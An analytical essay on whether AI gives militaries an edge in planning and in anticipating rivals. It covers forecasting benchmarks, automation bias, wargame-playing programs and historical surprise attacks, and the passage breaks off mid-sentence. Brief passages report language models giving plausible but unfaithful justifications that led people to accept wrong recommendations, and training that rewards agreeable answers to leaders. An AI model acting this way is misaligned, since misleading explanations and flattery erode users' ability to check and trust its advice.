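More data would help with some of this, but for the rarest events the data do not exist. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of observations and a good grasp of the physics, yet they can make reliable predictions only about a week ahead. There are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings. With so few examples, Probasco and her co-authors rate AI below traditional intelligence analysis, which can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. They suggest that software should report what it has observed, such as that unrest followed in 90 per cent of cases with the same three warning signs, rather than give a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. An officer can then ask how many cases there were.

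Officers can check the software's advice, but checking takes time. In the September experiment, the software saved about 18 minutes per plan, so an officer who spends 20 minutes verifying a plan would have finished sooner by writing it without the software. The time needed depends on what is being checked. Confirming that a plan respects the runway's limit of four landings a day is much quicker than devising an airlift, and ordinary software can do it instantly. To check an assumption about how the rival's coastguard will react, an officer has to go back to the intelligence and think the problem through, which is most of the work of planning. AI therefore saves the most time on the parts of a plan that computers could already verify.

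People may also check AI output less. Defense One describes research at the Wharton business school, published in January 2026, in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results or using their own judgement. Accuracy can make this worse, because an officer who has found no errors in many plans has little reason to read the next one closely. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and her co-authors cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

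An obvious error is easy to catch. Anyone who looks at a map will reject a plan that sends a warship through Australia. An error in a plausible plan is harder to catch because the reader has to suspect a fault before looking for one. Language models add to the difficulty because they can also produce a convincing justification for the plan. Probasco and her co-authors cite experiments in which models gave reasons that matched what users expected but not how the models had reached their answers. In other experiments they cite, such explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations.

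In the Israeli study, more information made officers as willing to rely on the system as on a human analyst. That is an improvement if the information lets them check the recommendation against the underlying intelligence. If it is only a well-written argument for the recommendation, it will raise their trust even when the recommendation is wrong.

### Compared with whom?

Unaided staffs also write bad plans, so none of this shows that they would do better without AI. In the September experiment, more than half of the plans that people wrote were not viable. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. To judge a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, we need to know how often the officers are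 wrong and whether they make the same mistakes as the tool. If their mistakes differ, an officer with a mediocre tool can do better than either alone.

This reply is convincing for tasks like those in DASH, where judges can score both sides and the software won. Current models are also much stronger than those of 2025, so newer tools would probably do better still. The reply does not settle the question for strategic advice, because governments have no error rate for their own judgements about whether a rival will back down. Without one, neither governments nor critics of the software can show whether it improves on those judgements.

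How much a force gains also depends on how well it adopts the software. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" and not on the technology. He compared a military that can't assimilate AI to someone served a feast with their jaw wired shut. Many of the other security experts interviewed for the paper, which was done for OpenAI, also named adoption as the decisive factor.

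In ChinaTalk's July 2025 interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig describes several obstacles to adopting AI. Too few senior officials understand it in depth. Organisations also tend to use a new tool to do their old work slightly better, as his law firm did when it decided that the personal computer would be great for word processing. His interviewer Teddy Collins, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, recalled officials who agreed that AI would be a very big deal and then proposed to speed up one process by 30 per cent. Danzig adds that firms that fail to adapt go bankrupt and others replace them, but a country has only one navy and has to reform it from within.

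The American record fits this argument. A former naval intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech (2026) attributes the use of AI against Iran to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people, although the language model involved was only a few years old. A rival that obtained the same model would not get the infrastructure or the people with it. Still, Danzig's claim is a judgement from experience and can be taken too far. No amount of staff training would have made the chatbots of 2023 competent campaign planners, and software that officers can instruct in plain English needs less assimilation than earlier systems did.

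The closest thing to an experimental test is the comparison at West Point, where two groups received the same kind of advice and the cadets were misled by it less than half as often as the other group. Training may not fully explain the difference, because the army also selects its cadets. But if training explains even part of it, two armed forces with identical software could get quite different results.

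## How well can AI anticipate a rival's moves?

Anticipating a rival involves several different tasks. Planners supplying the island want to know whether the rival will declare a blockade this month, which an outsider can estimate from public news. They also want to know what the rival's cabinet has already decided in private. And they have to predict how the rival's admirals will respond to the convoy, while those admirals try to predict what the planners will do. Software may be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, research on privacy, and games, respectively.

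### Forecasting from public information

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. For each question they take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They square the gap and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose two analysts forecast each week, for ten weeks, whether the rival will stop a supply ship, and it does so in two of those weeks. Analyst A says 20 per cent every week and scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. Analyst B says 10 per cent in the eight weeks without a stop and 60 per cent in the other two, and scores (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4²)/10 = 0.04. Both analysts' forecasts average 20 per cent, but B scores better because B gave higher probabilities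 in the weeks when the rival stopped a ship.

In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.149 for a human crowd and about 0.20 for GPT-4. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison between o3 and the crowd is rough. Lu concludes that experts were still far ahead, at 0.0225, but that is their median score, which a few bad misses barely affect. Their mean score on the questions they answered was 0.157, so these figures don't establish that experts were ahead of o3.

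AI has since improved a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, on questions whose answers are not yet known. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower scores are better. By July 2026 the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was not statistically significant. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability.

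There is good reason to discount this result. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark compares improving machines with an old human record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the time gap grows less reliable as the gap widens. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

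The other reason is that ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own test models, which lack the search tools of the best entries, scored 68.1 out of 100 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The superforecasters also had the price, so comparing them with the AI entries is fair in this respect. But a military headquarters often has to ask questions no market covers, such as whether submarines have orders to attack a convoy whose sailing date is secret.

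In a Metaculus forecasting tournament for bots, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of bots by the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead means that the winning team typically gave the true outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the losing team did, and a 1-point lead means about 1 per cent more. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a lead of only 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to rule out luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for the summer. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

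On ordinary questions about public events, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models lag specialised forecasting systems by about six months. He also points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, whereas a staff with a good AI forecaster could ask about every port, minister and coastguard flotilla each morning.

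### War is a small part of the evidence

Most tournament questions are not about war. Typical questions in the spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to go public. Geopolitics was among the categories, but Metaculus breaks down the results by question format, not topic. ForecastBench generates some questions from ACLED, a database of armed conflicts, but its scores combine them with questions about share prices and Wikipedia.

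In Lu's results by topic, the o3 model scored 0.120 on politics and government, better than its overall score, but many of those questions concerned American politics, such as when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would hold a debate. Elections are easier to forecast than surprise attacks because they have polls and a fixed date. Lu also found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek left nine questions about relations between China and Taiwan unanswered because the company's service censors the subject, so a Taiwanese planner would need a different supplier.

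Language models did much worse in an evaluation of conflict forecasts, though the models tested were older. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested how well models predicted escalation in many countries. GPT-4o never predicted it in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. A simple statistical model caught all five using eleven numbers about recent events, without the country's name, but its reported accuracy implies that it also raised about 17 false alarms. Another language model made the opposite error on the most neglected conflicts, predicting escalation every time.

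GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current systems would probably do better. The more lasting problem is that the usual score hardly punishes this kind of failure. A forecaster who gave escalation a probability of zero in all 120 cases would have a Brier score of 5/120, or 0.042, which looks excellent. The algebra shows why. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

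q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster controls only the part of the expected Brier score that comes from the difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true chance of an attack this month is 5 per cent and the forecast is 1 per cent, the error adds just 0.0016 to the expected score. The difference in score between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025 was more than ten times as large. Yet a government might put its forces on alert at 5 per cent and not at 1 per cent. A leaderboard based on average scores could therefore rank two systems as equals even though only one gives useful warning of war.

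Tuning a system for forecasting tournaments may even make its warnings worse. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions, since most weeks resemble the week before, but it is unhelpful in the rare week when an enemy attacks. Governments have also made the mistake of giving the status quo too much weight.

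Testing forecasts on past wars would provide more cases than testing them on a single new one, but a model's training data may include how the past wars went. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this problem by using a conflict that began after the models' training ended. However, one war provides only a few important outcomes, and they are closely related.

Planners also need conditional forecasts, which tournaments rarely score. For example, they may need to know whether a rival will open fire if a convoy sails under escort, and whether it will do so if small boats go at night instead. Alexander lists such questions among the field's remaining challenges. The forecasts are hard to grade because the government carries out only one plan. If it sends the escorted convoy, nobody learns whether the forecast about the small boats was right.

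### Inferring what a rival keeps secret

Pruet and colleagues use the term "social secrets" for facts about people, such as a cabinet's deliberations on war plans, that stay hidden because security measures keep outsiders away and because human behaviour is hard to predict. They argue that if AI makes behaviour easier to predict, the second protection weakens even if the first holds. In the extreme case, AI could approximate what ministers said in private without any spy or leak. They pose this as an open question, and ask whether AI will reduce how long states can keep secrets.

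Part of the argument is plainly right, because intelligence analysts already infer hidden decisions from public evidence. Before a landing on the island, the rival would have to charter ferries, cancel leave, move blood supplies and keep certain ministers in the capital. A system that processed every shipping notice and local newspaper would detect more of these signs than a team of analysts could. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, worries that enemies will do the same to the United States, finding American forces through "patterns in the way we do operations".

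The studies that the paper cites support a more modest claim. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 per cent of people in a set of mobile-phone records. Luc Rocher and colleagues (2019) estimated that fifteen demographic facts would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset. Both studies are about matching existing records to people. The third is closer to prediction. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological theories did. But those participants faced simple, repeated tasks with little at stake.

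Language models can also infer facts that people never meant to reveal. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models ordinary Reddit posts and had them guess the writers' home towns, incomes and other personal details. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. However, a person's home town is a stable fact that affects much of what they write, and thousands of other people have written about living there. A cabinet's decision could be harder to infer, because it may be only a week old and the people who know about it are trying to hide it.

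The traces a rival leaves are often ambiguous. Suppose analysts initially put the chance that it has decided to land troops at 2 per cent, then see preparations that are ten times as likely if it has decided to land as if it is only holding an exercise. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17 per cent. That is a valuable warning, but far from certainty. Better software can find more evidence, but that evidence will not separate the two cases if the rival prepares for exercises exactly as it would for war. Leaders also sometimes order preparations before they have made up their minds, so there may be no decision to detect.

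Researchers could fairly test the strong claim by asking a model to reconstruct cabinet meetings from the public record of the time, then comparing its answers with minutes that a government releases only after the model's training has ended. None of the studies that Pruet and colleagues cite does this. Until someone does, a government will have little basis for deciding how far to believe a model's fluent account of its rival's deliberations.

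### Predicting an opponent who reacts

Suppose planning software must choose a convoy's route to an island. The rival's coastguard has watched the northern approach for ten weeks, so the software recommends the southern one. If the rival's staff expect this, they will move their ships south, and the recommendation will send the convoy into them. Games with hidden information test whether AI can handle an opponent who anticipates its choices. Forecasting tournaments do not, because they cover outcomes such as Tesla's deliveries, which the company doesn't change to make forecasters wrong.

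In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 researchers at Meta published Cicero, a program that learned from about 125,000 online games. Cicero predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation, adjusted the predictions for how the players would respond to one another, then chose its own moves and wrote messages to support those moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game.

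Cicero's success depended less on reading people than this suggests. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had Cicero play experienced players in about two dozen games. Cicero usually won, but they attribute this mainly to its tactics on the board and found that people were still better at persuasion and deception.

Stratego hides more information, because each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see and mostly learns an enemy piece's rank by fighting it. DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) learned the game without human examples, by playing about 5.5 billion games against itself, and then won 42 of 50 online games against expert players. Samuel Sokota and colleagues (2025) built a program that plays far better than any human and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

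DeepNash looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own, rather than trying to predict its particular opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play guarantees a minimum average result however the opponent behaves, so a program can win without understanding its opponent.

Some military problems are close enough to Stratego for the result to be encouraging. A submarine hunting a convoy and the escorts hunting the submarine have directly opposed aims, and their contest, like most tactical problems, recurs often enough to simulate well. Political crises recur too rarely for that, and the aims are only partly opposed, because both governments would usually prefer some settlement to a war. Each one's best move therefore depends on what the other expects, and the guarantee no longer holds.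 Diplomacy researchers met a mild form of this problem when programs that had practised only against copies of themselves developed habits that human players did not share, and did badly in games with people. Cicero needed 125,000 human games to learn how people play, and no comparable archive of crises exists.

Stratego also has a fixed set of legal moves, whereas a government under pressure may do something nobody listed, such as cutting a data cable or seizing an airliner. Software can practice on millions of simulated crises, but somebody first has to program how the rival's leaders behave. The software then learns to beat those simulated leaders, and that skill may not carry over to the real ones.

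General-purpose language models partly escape this criticism because they learn from histories, memoirs and doctrine, as human analysts do, and can reason about situations they have never practised. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that such models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Unlike a mathematical proof, however, a prediction of what a rival admiral will do cannot be checked before a government relies on it. Language models playing national leaders have also misjudged each other's moves in simulated crises run by the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne.

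Even a very good reasoner has few close precedents for running supplies past a great power's blockade. The best known are Berlin in 1948 and Cuba in 1962, and in both cases the two sides avoided a battle over the supply route. Even if the true chance of a battle were 75 per cent, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of two peaceful outcomes in a row. The record is therefore compatible with almost any forecast for the island, and a narrower estimate has to come from knowing what the particular leaders want and what they believe about the other side.

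## Why have states been taken by surprise?

Before several of the worst surprise attacks of the past century, somebody on the victim's side had good evidence of what was coming. These cases help show how much a better forecast would have changed. For a warning to be useful, somebody must collect the signs and interpret them correctly, and the people in charge must believe the interpretation and act in time. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, applies a similar series of steps, from the strategy scholar Thomas Mahnken, to Pearl Harbor and the October 1973 war.

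If a rival plans to land troops on an island, a port agent might notice that it has chartered thirty ferries. For the defender to be ready, an analyst has to work out that the ferries are for soldiers rather than holiday travellers, ministers have to accept this, and the garrison needs time to mine the beaches. Forecasting software mainly helps the analyst. Planning software can also help the garrison by working out beforehand what it could do with two days' notice. Neither does much to persuade a minister who has already made up his mind.

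### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii. Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), explained the surprise by separating signals (the evidence that pointed to the attack) from noise (the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere or to nothing). In a 1965 essay, which the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967) reprinted for trainees, she warned that signals look obvious only afterwards, as clues do to someone who reads the end of a detective story first.

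American intelligence collection was good but had one serious gap. Codebreakers could read messages in Japan's main diplomatic code, often before the intended recipients did, but they had broken none of its military codes. The US Navy instead followed Japanese warships by their radio call signs. Japan changed these on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the Navy had not identified the new ones by 7 December. The Japanese carriers kept radio silence on the way to Hawaii while stations on land sent false traffic. Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer, assumed that the carriers were still in Japanese waters.

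On 27 November 1941 the Navy warned its commanders of a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya. Washington also told commanders not to alarm civilians and to let Japan commit the first overt act. In the week before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel's staff checked seven reports of submarines near the harbour, all of them false. About an hour before the attack, Army radar operators saw a group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

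Before the attack on Hawaii, US officials misinterpreted the intelligence, and the commanders there then took too few precautions against a war they knew was likely. Commanders can still fail to act even when they are certain of the danger. In the Philippines, General Douglas MacArthur learned of the attack on Hawaii at least nine hours before the Japanese first attacked his own forces, but they still found his aircraft parked wing-tip to wing-tip.

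Software would have saved time. The longest recorded delay between intercepting a Japanese message and translating it was 54 days, and a language model could now translate such a message in seconds. A program with access to all the intelligence might also have combined facts that the Army and Navy held separately, such as the changed call signs and the burning of codes at Japanese diplomatic posts. But both services were withholding information under orders, to protect their sources, and similar orders would restrict a shared database today.

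Planning software might have made one error worse. American officers thought that torpedoes dropped from aircraft would not work in water as shallow as Pearl Harbor's, and did not know that Japan had just fitted its torpedoes with fins to solve the problem. A simulation using the old assumption would have ruled out the torpedo attack. A good forecaster with all the evidence might have put war within two weeks at, say, 90 per cent and a raid on Hawaii at 5 per cent. Those odds should have been enough to keep more patrol aircraft in the air, though no one had done so after American war games that opened with a raid on the harbour.

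### The German invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941

When about three million German troops invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, they achieved surprise mainly because of Stalin's mistaken beliefs. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) argues that Stalin had abundant warning but thought he could avert an attack by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures. German deception encouraged him, partly through rumours that the troops were there to back up demands on Moscow, which gave him reason to expect an ultimatum before any fighting.

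Stalin's officials also had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear, because he had had several heads of military intelligence shot. In March 1941 their successor, Filipp Golikov, gave him an outline close to the real German plan, but advised him to treat talk of war that spring as disinformation.

A forecasting tool would have added one more correct warning to the many Stalin already had. His mistake was partly about whether Soviet preparations would themselves provoke an attack. He had reason to ask, since Russia's mobilisation in July 1914 had helped to bring Germany into the war. A planning tool could have helped, if Stalin had read its output, by listing precautions that Germany would barely notice, such as dispersing the aircraft on forward airfields, and comparing the harm of taking them needlessly with the harm of leaving them out.

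### Israel in 1973 and 2023

In October 1973 Israel's intelligence officers relied on a theory they called "the Concept". They believed Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force would not be ready before the winter. Egypt's planners also doubted that their air force could break through Israel's defences, so they decided to send ground troops across the Suez Canal without bombing Israel's airfields first.

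Copple describes how Egypt disguised its preparations for the 1973 war as a routine exercise. Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts expected to see troops there. About a week before the war, it announced a call-up of reservists for the exercise, then said it had released 20,000 of them. Israel's plans assumed 48 hours of clear warning, the time it needed to mobilise. Its commanders recognised on 5 October that this was not an ordinary exercise and began a partial call-up the next morning, the day Egypt attacked.

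An earlier alarm had made matters worse. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, notes that the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had disagreed with and could not win the argument in October.

A program trained on Egypt's past exercises would probably have repeated the analysts' mistake, because every earlier build-up had ended with the soldiers going home. A red-team program could have done better if an officer had asked it how Egypt might attack without beating Israel's air force. It might have proposed a short advance across the canal, protected by the anti-aircraft missiles Egypt had been buying. That would have given Zeira's staff a reason to watch the bridging equipment as well as the airfields, though it would not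 have shown that an attack was imminent.

Israel had much more specific evidence before 7 October 2023, when Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, attacked army bases and villages, and took hostages. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found an outline of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and obtained a detailed version in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan saw it as a guide for building up Hamas's forces rather than something Hamas would soon carry out. Israel's Southern Command prepared for, at worst, an attack by several dozen fighters at six to eight points.

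Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. When one of them, a sergeant known as V, warned of it, a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to IDA, an American defence research institute. In July 2022 a general did order preparations for war based on the plan, but Ynetnews found that no action followed. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time of the attack, has said he first learned of the plan several weeks afterwards.

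A panel commissioned by the military and led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 inquiries into the October 7 failure. It concluded that Israel did not lack information and that proper analysis could and should have led to an alert, as JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry by October 2026 (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*), so political leaders' role is less clear.

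Better software could have helped more in this case than in the other four. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had first discovered it in 2018. A search program could have immediately matched the 2018 version with the later one, and linked both to Hamas's exercises in seizing bases and its growing ability to breach the border fence. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynetnews that commanders who knew how long Hamas had been working on the plan might have asked for more troops.

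But better searching would not have settled whether Hamas wanted a war. The prevailing view was that Israel had deterred Hamas and that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was behaving pragmatically. Shortly before the attack, the army set up red teams to question that view, and at the end of September they largely endorsed it. A language model reading the same assessments might well have endorsed it too.

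### Ukraine, 2022

American and British intelligence correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming* reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 sent Kyiv memos about the danger at the end of October 2021, but Ukrainian officials seemed unconvinced. Among the NATO allies, only Britain and the Baltic states took the American warning seriously, according to The Brussels Times' *US warned of Russian invasion for months but EU dithered*. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against classifying every warning as simply a success or a failure, and this one convinced the British government but not the French.

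Some governments had reasons to doubt the American and British warnings. American and British intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and the two governments could not reveal all their sources. Critics also accused them of raising false alarms, a risk that RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* discusses. One German official told the *Financial Times* that Germany saw the same Russian preparations but interpreted the intention behind them differently. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had expected the conquest of Ukraine to cost Russia too much. They were right about the cost, but HCSS's *Blinded by Bias* (2025) attributes the misreading mainly to cognitive biases. Many experts also misjudged the two armies, and CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* calls their assessments "wildly at variance with reality".

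A forecast that did not depend on trusting Washington would have been useful in Paris and Berlin. Software could have produced one from commercial satellite images, Russian statements and reports of field hospitals near the border, and officials could have inspected the evidence behind it. The forecast would still have had to account for the French analysts' point that an invasion was a bad idea.

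Planning software that searches for the rival's best move will tend to discard moves that would harm the rival, but attackers often make such moves. Raad Saad, who drew up Hamas's plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. In 1941 both Germany and Japan began wars that destroyed their own regimes. Wohlstetter observed that the Americans underestimated the risks Japan would take and that Japan underestimated America's willingness to respond. To predict such attacks, a red-team program has to reproduce the rival's mistaken beliefs, which is harder than choosing good moves for the rival.

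### Do leaders ignore good warnings?

Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. He also doubts that reorganising intelligence can solve the problem, because the evidence is usually ambiguous, leaders have little time to hear competing analyses, and most remedies create new problems.

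Stalin fits this argument almost perfectly, and Ukraine and its doubting allies in 2022 fit it well. Israel fits less neatly, because much of the disbelief was inside the intelligence service. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many military intelligence officers gave warnings in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Nobody had shown Halevi the plan, so he could not have disbelieved it. Pearl Harbor fits worst, because although commanders there underreacted to a general warning of war, nobody had told them that carriers were on their way to Hawaii.

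The claim that warnings usually exist and somebody fails to act on them holds up better than the narrower claim about political leaders. This matters for AI because, in four of the five cases, a tool that only gathered more evidence would have improved the part of the process that already worked best.

However, the sample is skewed. Historians study attacks that surprised somebody, and they can usually find an official who predicted the attack. They pay less attention to similar predictions that were not followed by an attack. Intelligence successes, such as attacks prevented by a timely warning, also get little attention, as Betts discussed on the War Room podcast. Whether a leader was foolish to dismiss a warning depends partly on how often similar warnings had been wrong.

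### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on any given day. A warning system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on only 1 in 1,000 of the days without one. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, one would expect one attack, which the system will almost certainly catch, and ten false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular alarm is real:

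P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

An alarm therefore means about a 9 per cent chance of attack. If the system caught every attack, that chance would rise only to 9.1 per cent, but cutting false alarms to 1 day in 10,000 would raise it to about 50 per cent.

This imaginary system is far better than most real ones. It gives a false alarm about once every three years, while Kimmel's staff received seven false submarine reports in a week. Only about 23 per cent of the alarms from the simple statistical model that outperformed GPT-4o at predicting escalation were correct, and its task was easier because escalation was relatively common, occurring in 1 in 24 cases.

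The same alarm is much more likely to be correct during a crisis. If the daily chance of attack has risen to 1 in 100, the probability of an attack after an alarm is 91 per cent. But a crisis also produces more activity that looks like preparation for an attack. If false alarms rise to 1 day in 20, the probability falls to 17 per cent. A rival can cause more false alarms on purpose, as Egypt did with its yearly exercises.

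Even a 9 per cent chance of attack may justify a precaution. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of attack multiplied by the loss it would prevent, which here is about one-eleventh of that loss. Recalling crews from leave would easily pass this test, but calling up the entire reserve might not. Wohlstetter thought that the United States could act on ambiguous warning in the Cuban missile crisis because it had "sliced very thin" its response. It began with more reconnaissance and a naval quarantine, and had further steps ready. Planning software could prepare many small responses like these in advance.

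Some small responses have large effects because the rival sees them. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) advises governments to ask whether a precaution is visible and whether they can reverse it. It also argues that AI speeds up detecting unusual activity more than judging what it means, so leaders may feel pressure to respond before they understand it. Waiting is also risky. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* analyses the choice between alerting a leader now and waiting for better evidence. Israel in 1973 needed two days to mobilise, so to be ready it had to act at least two days before an attack.

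The formula leaves out how false alarms affect people. Before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark decided against sending Kimmel further warnings about Japan because he did not want to "cry wolf", and Elazar had a similar experience in 1973. Software need not grow weary of false alarms as a staff can, so it has the advantage of being able to judge each new alarm on its merits.

Nobody can measure the false-alarm rate very well. If a rival calls off an attack because the victim looks ready, a correct alarm will look false. An attack can also come close without anyone on the other side noticing. Israel's later investigations found that Hamas had come close to launching its plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence had missed it both times. A model trained on that record would have learned to treat the signs present on those days as harmless.

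### An adviser with no career to lose

One reply to Betts is that officials often stay silent for reasons that do not apply to software. Golikov had reason to fear for his life, and a sergeant may fear losing a promotion. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes testimony from soldiers and lookouts, gathered by an Israeli group called the October Council, that personnel still fear raising warnings. An AI system has no promotion to lose, so it could present the case for an unwelcome conclusion every morning and send the chief of staff the same analysis it gives a sergeant.

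How much this helps depends on when the system dissents. If it predicts an attack every day whatever the evidence, its predictions can't help anyone distinguish a quiet day from the eve of war. Human devil's advocates have the same problem, and Betts lists devil's advocacy among the remedies that are at best mixed blessings. A more useful dissenter would point to facts that the majority view explains badly, such as Hamas's rehearsals for seizing bases, and specify in advance what further evidence would show that the majority was wrong.

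Leaders can still ignore a warning from an AI system. Stalin rejected warnings from many independent sources, and nothing suggests that he would have deferred to a machine. An AI warning with no visible evidence behind it may be even easier to dismiss than a sergeant's, since Shereshevsky and his colleagues found that Israeli personnel preferred human sources.

Leaders can also end up with a system that agrees with them. Developers train language models partly on people's approval, which can reward agreeable answers. Someone at headquarters also chooses the system's instructions and the files it uses, and a minister who dislikes the morning analysis can have those instructions changed. The officer who configures the system has a career to protect and the company that sells it wants its contract renewed, so both have a reason to please leaders. The advice can also be distorted without anyone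 intending it, because officials may ask for signs of the threat they already have in mind, as Soviet leaders did with the RYAN warning programme.

Giving every agency the same system would add to the risk. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of one of Betts's later books, says he has criticised "fusion" centres, which combine the work of several intelligence agencies, partly because they reduce competition between analysts. A shared model could have the same effect, and Bar-Joseph blamed conformity for the 2023 surprise. Governments could reduce this risk by using several models with different instructions, and by recording each forecast so that people embarrassed by it cannot alter the record.

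## Could planning further ahead be decisive?

The best argument that AI planning could give a decisive edge is that a side can see every ship its rival moves and still lose because it cannot work out where the moves lead. The software would need to follow the consequences of a plan further than the rival's staff can, but it would not need to know what political leaders are thinking.

### How a trap works

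In their February 2026 paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues describe planning depth as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably judge consequences, given realistic limits on time, computing and the quality of information. They argue that many operations contain traps, which are moves that look good a few steps ahead but prove to be losing when the planner looks further. Their classic example is reorganising supply lines. A side that plans far enough ahead to recognise a trap can set it for a rival that does not.

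Suppose the staff supplying the island must choose between the large convoy and the small boats. The convoy could lead to this sequence:

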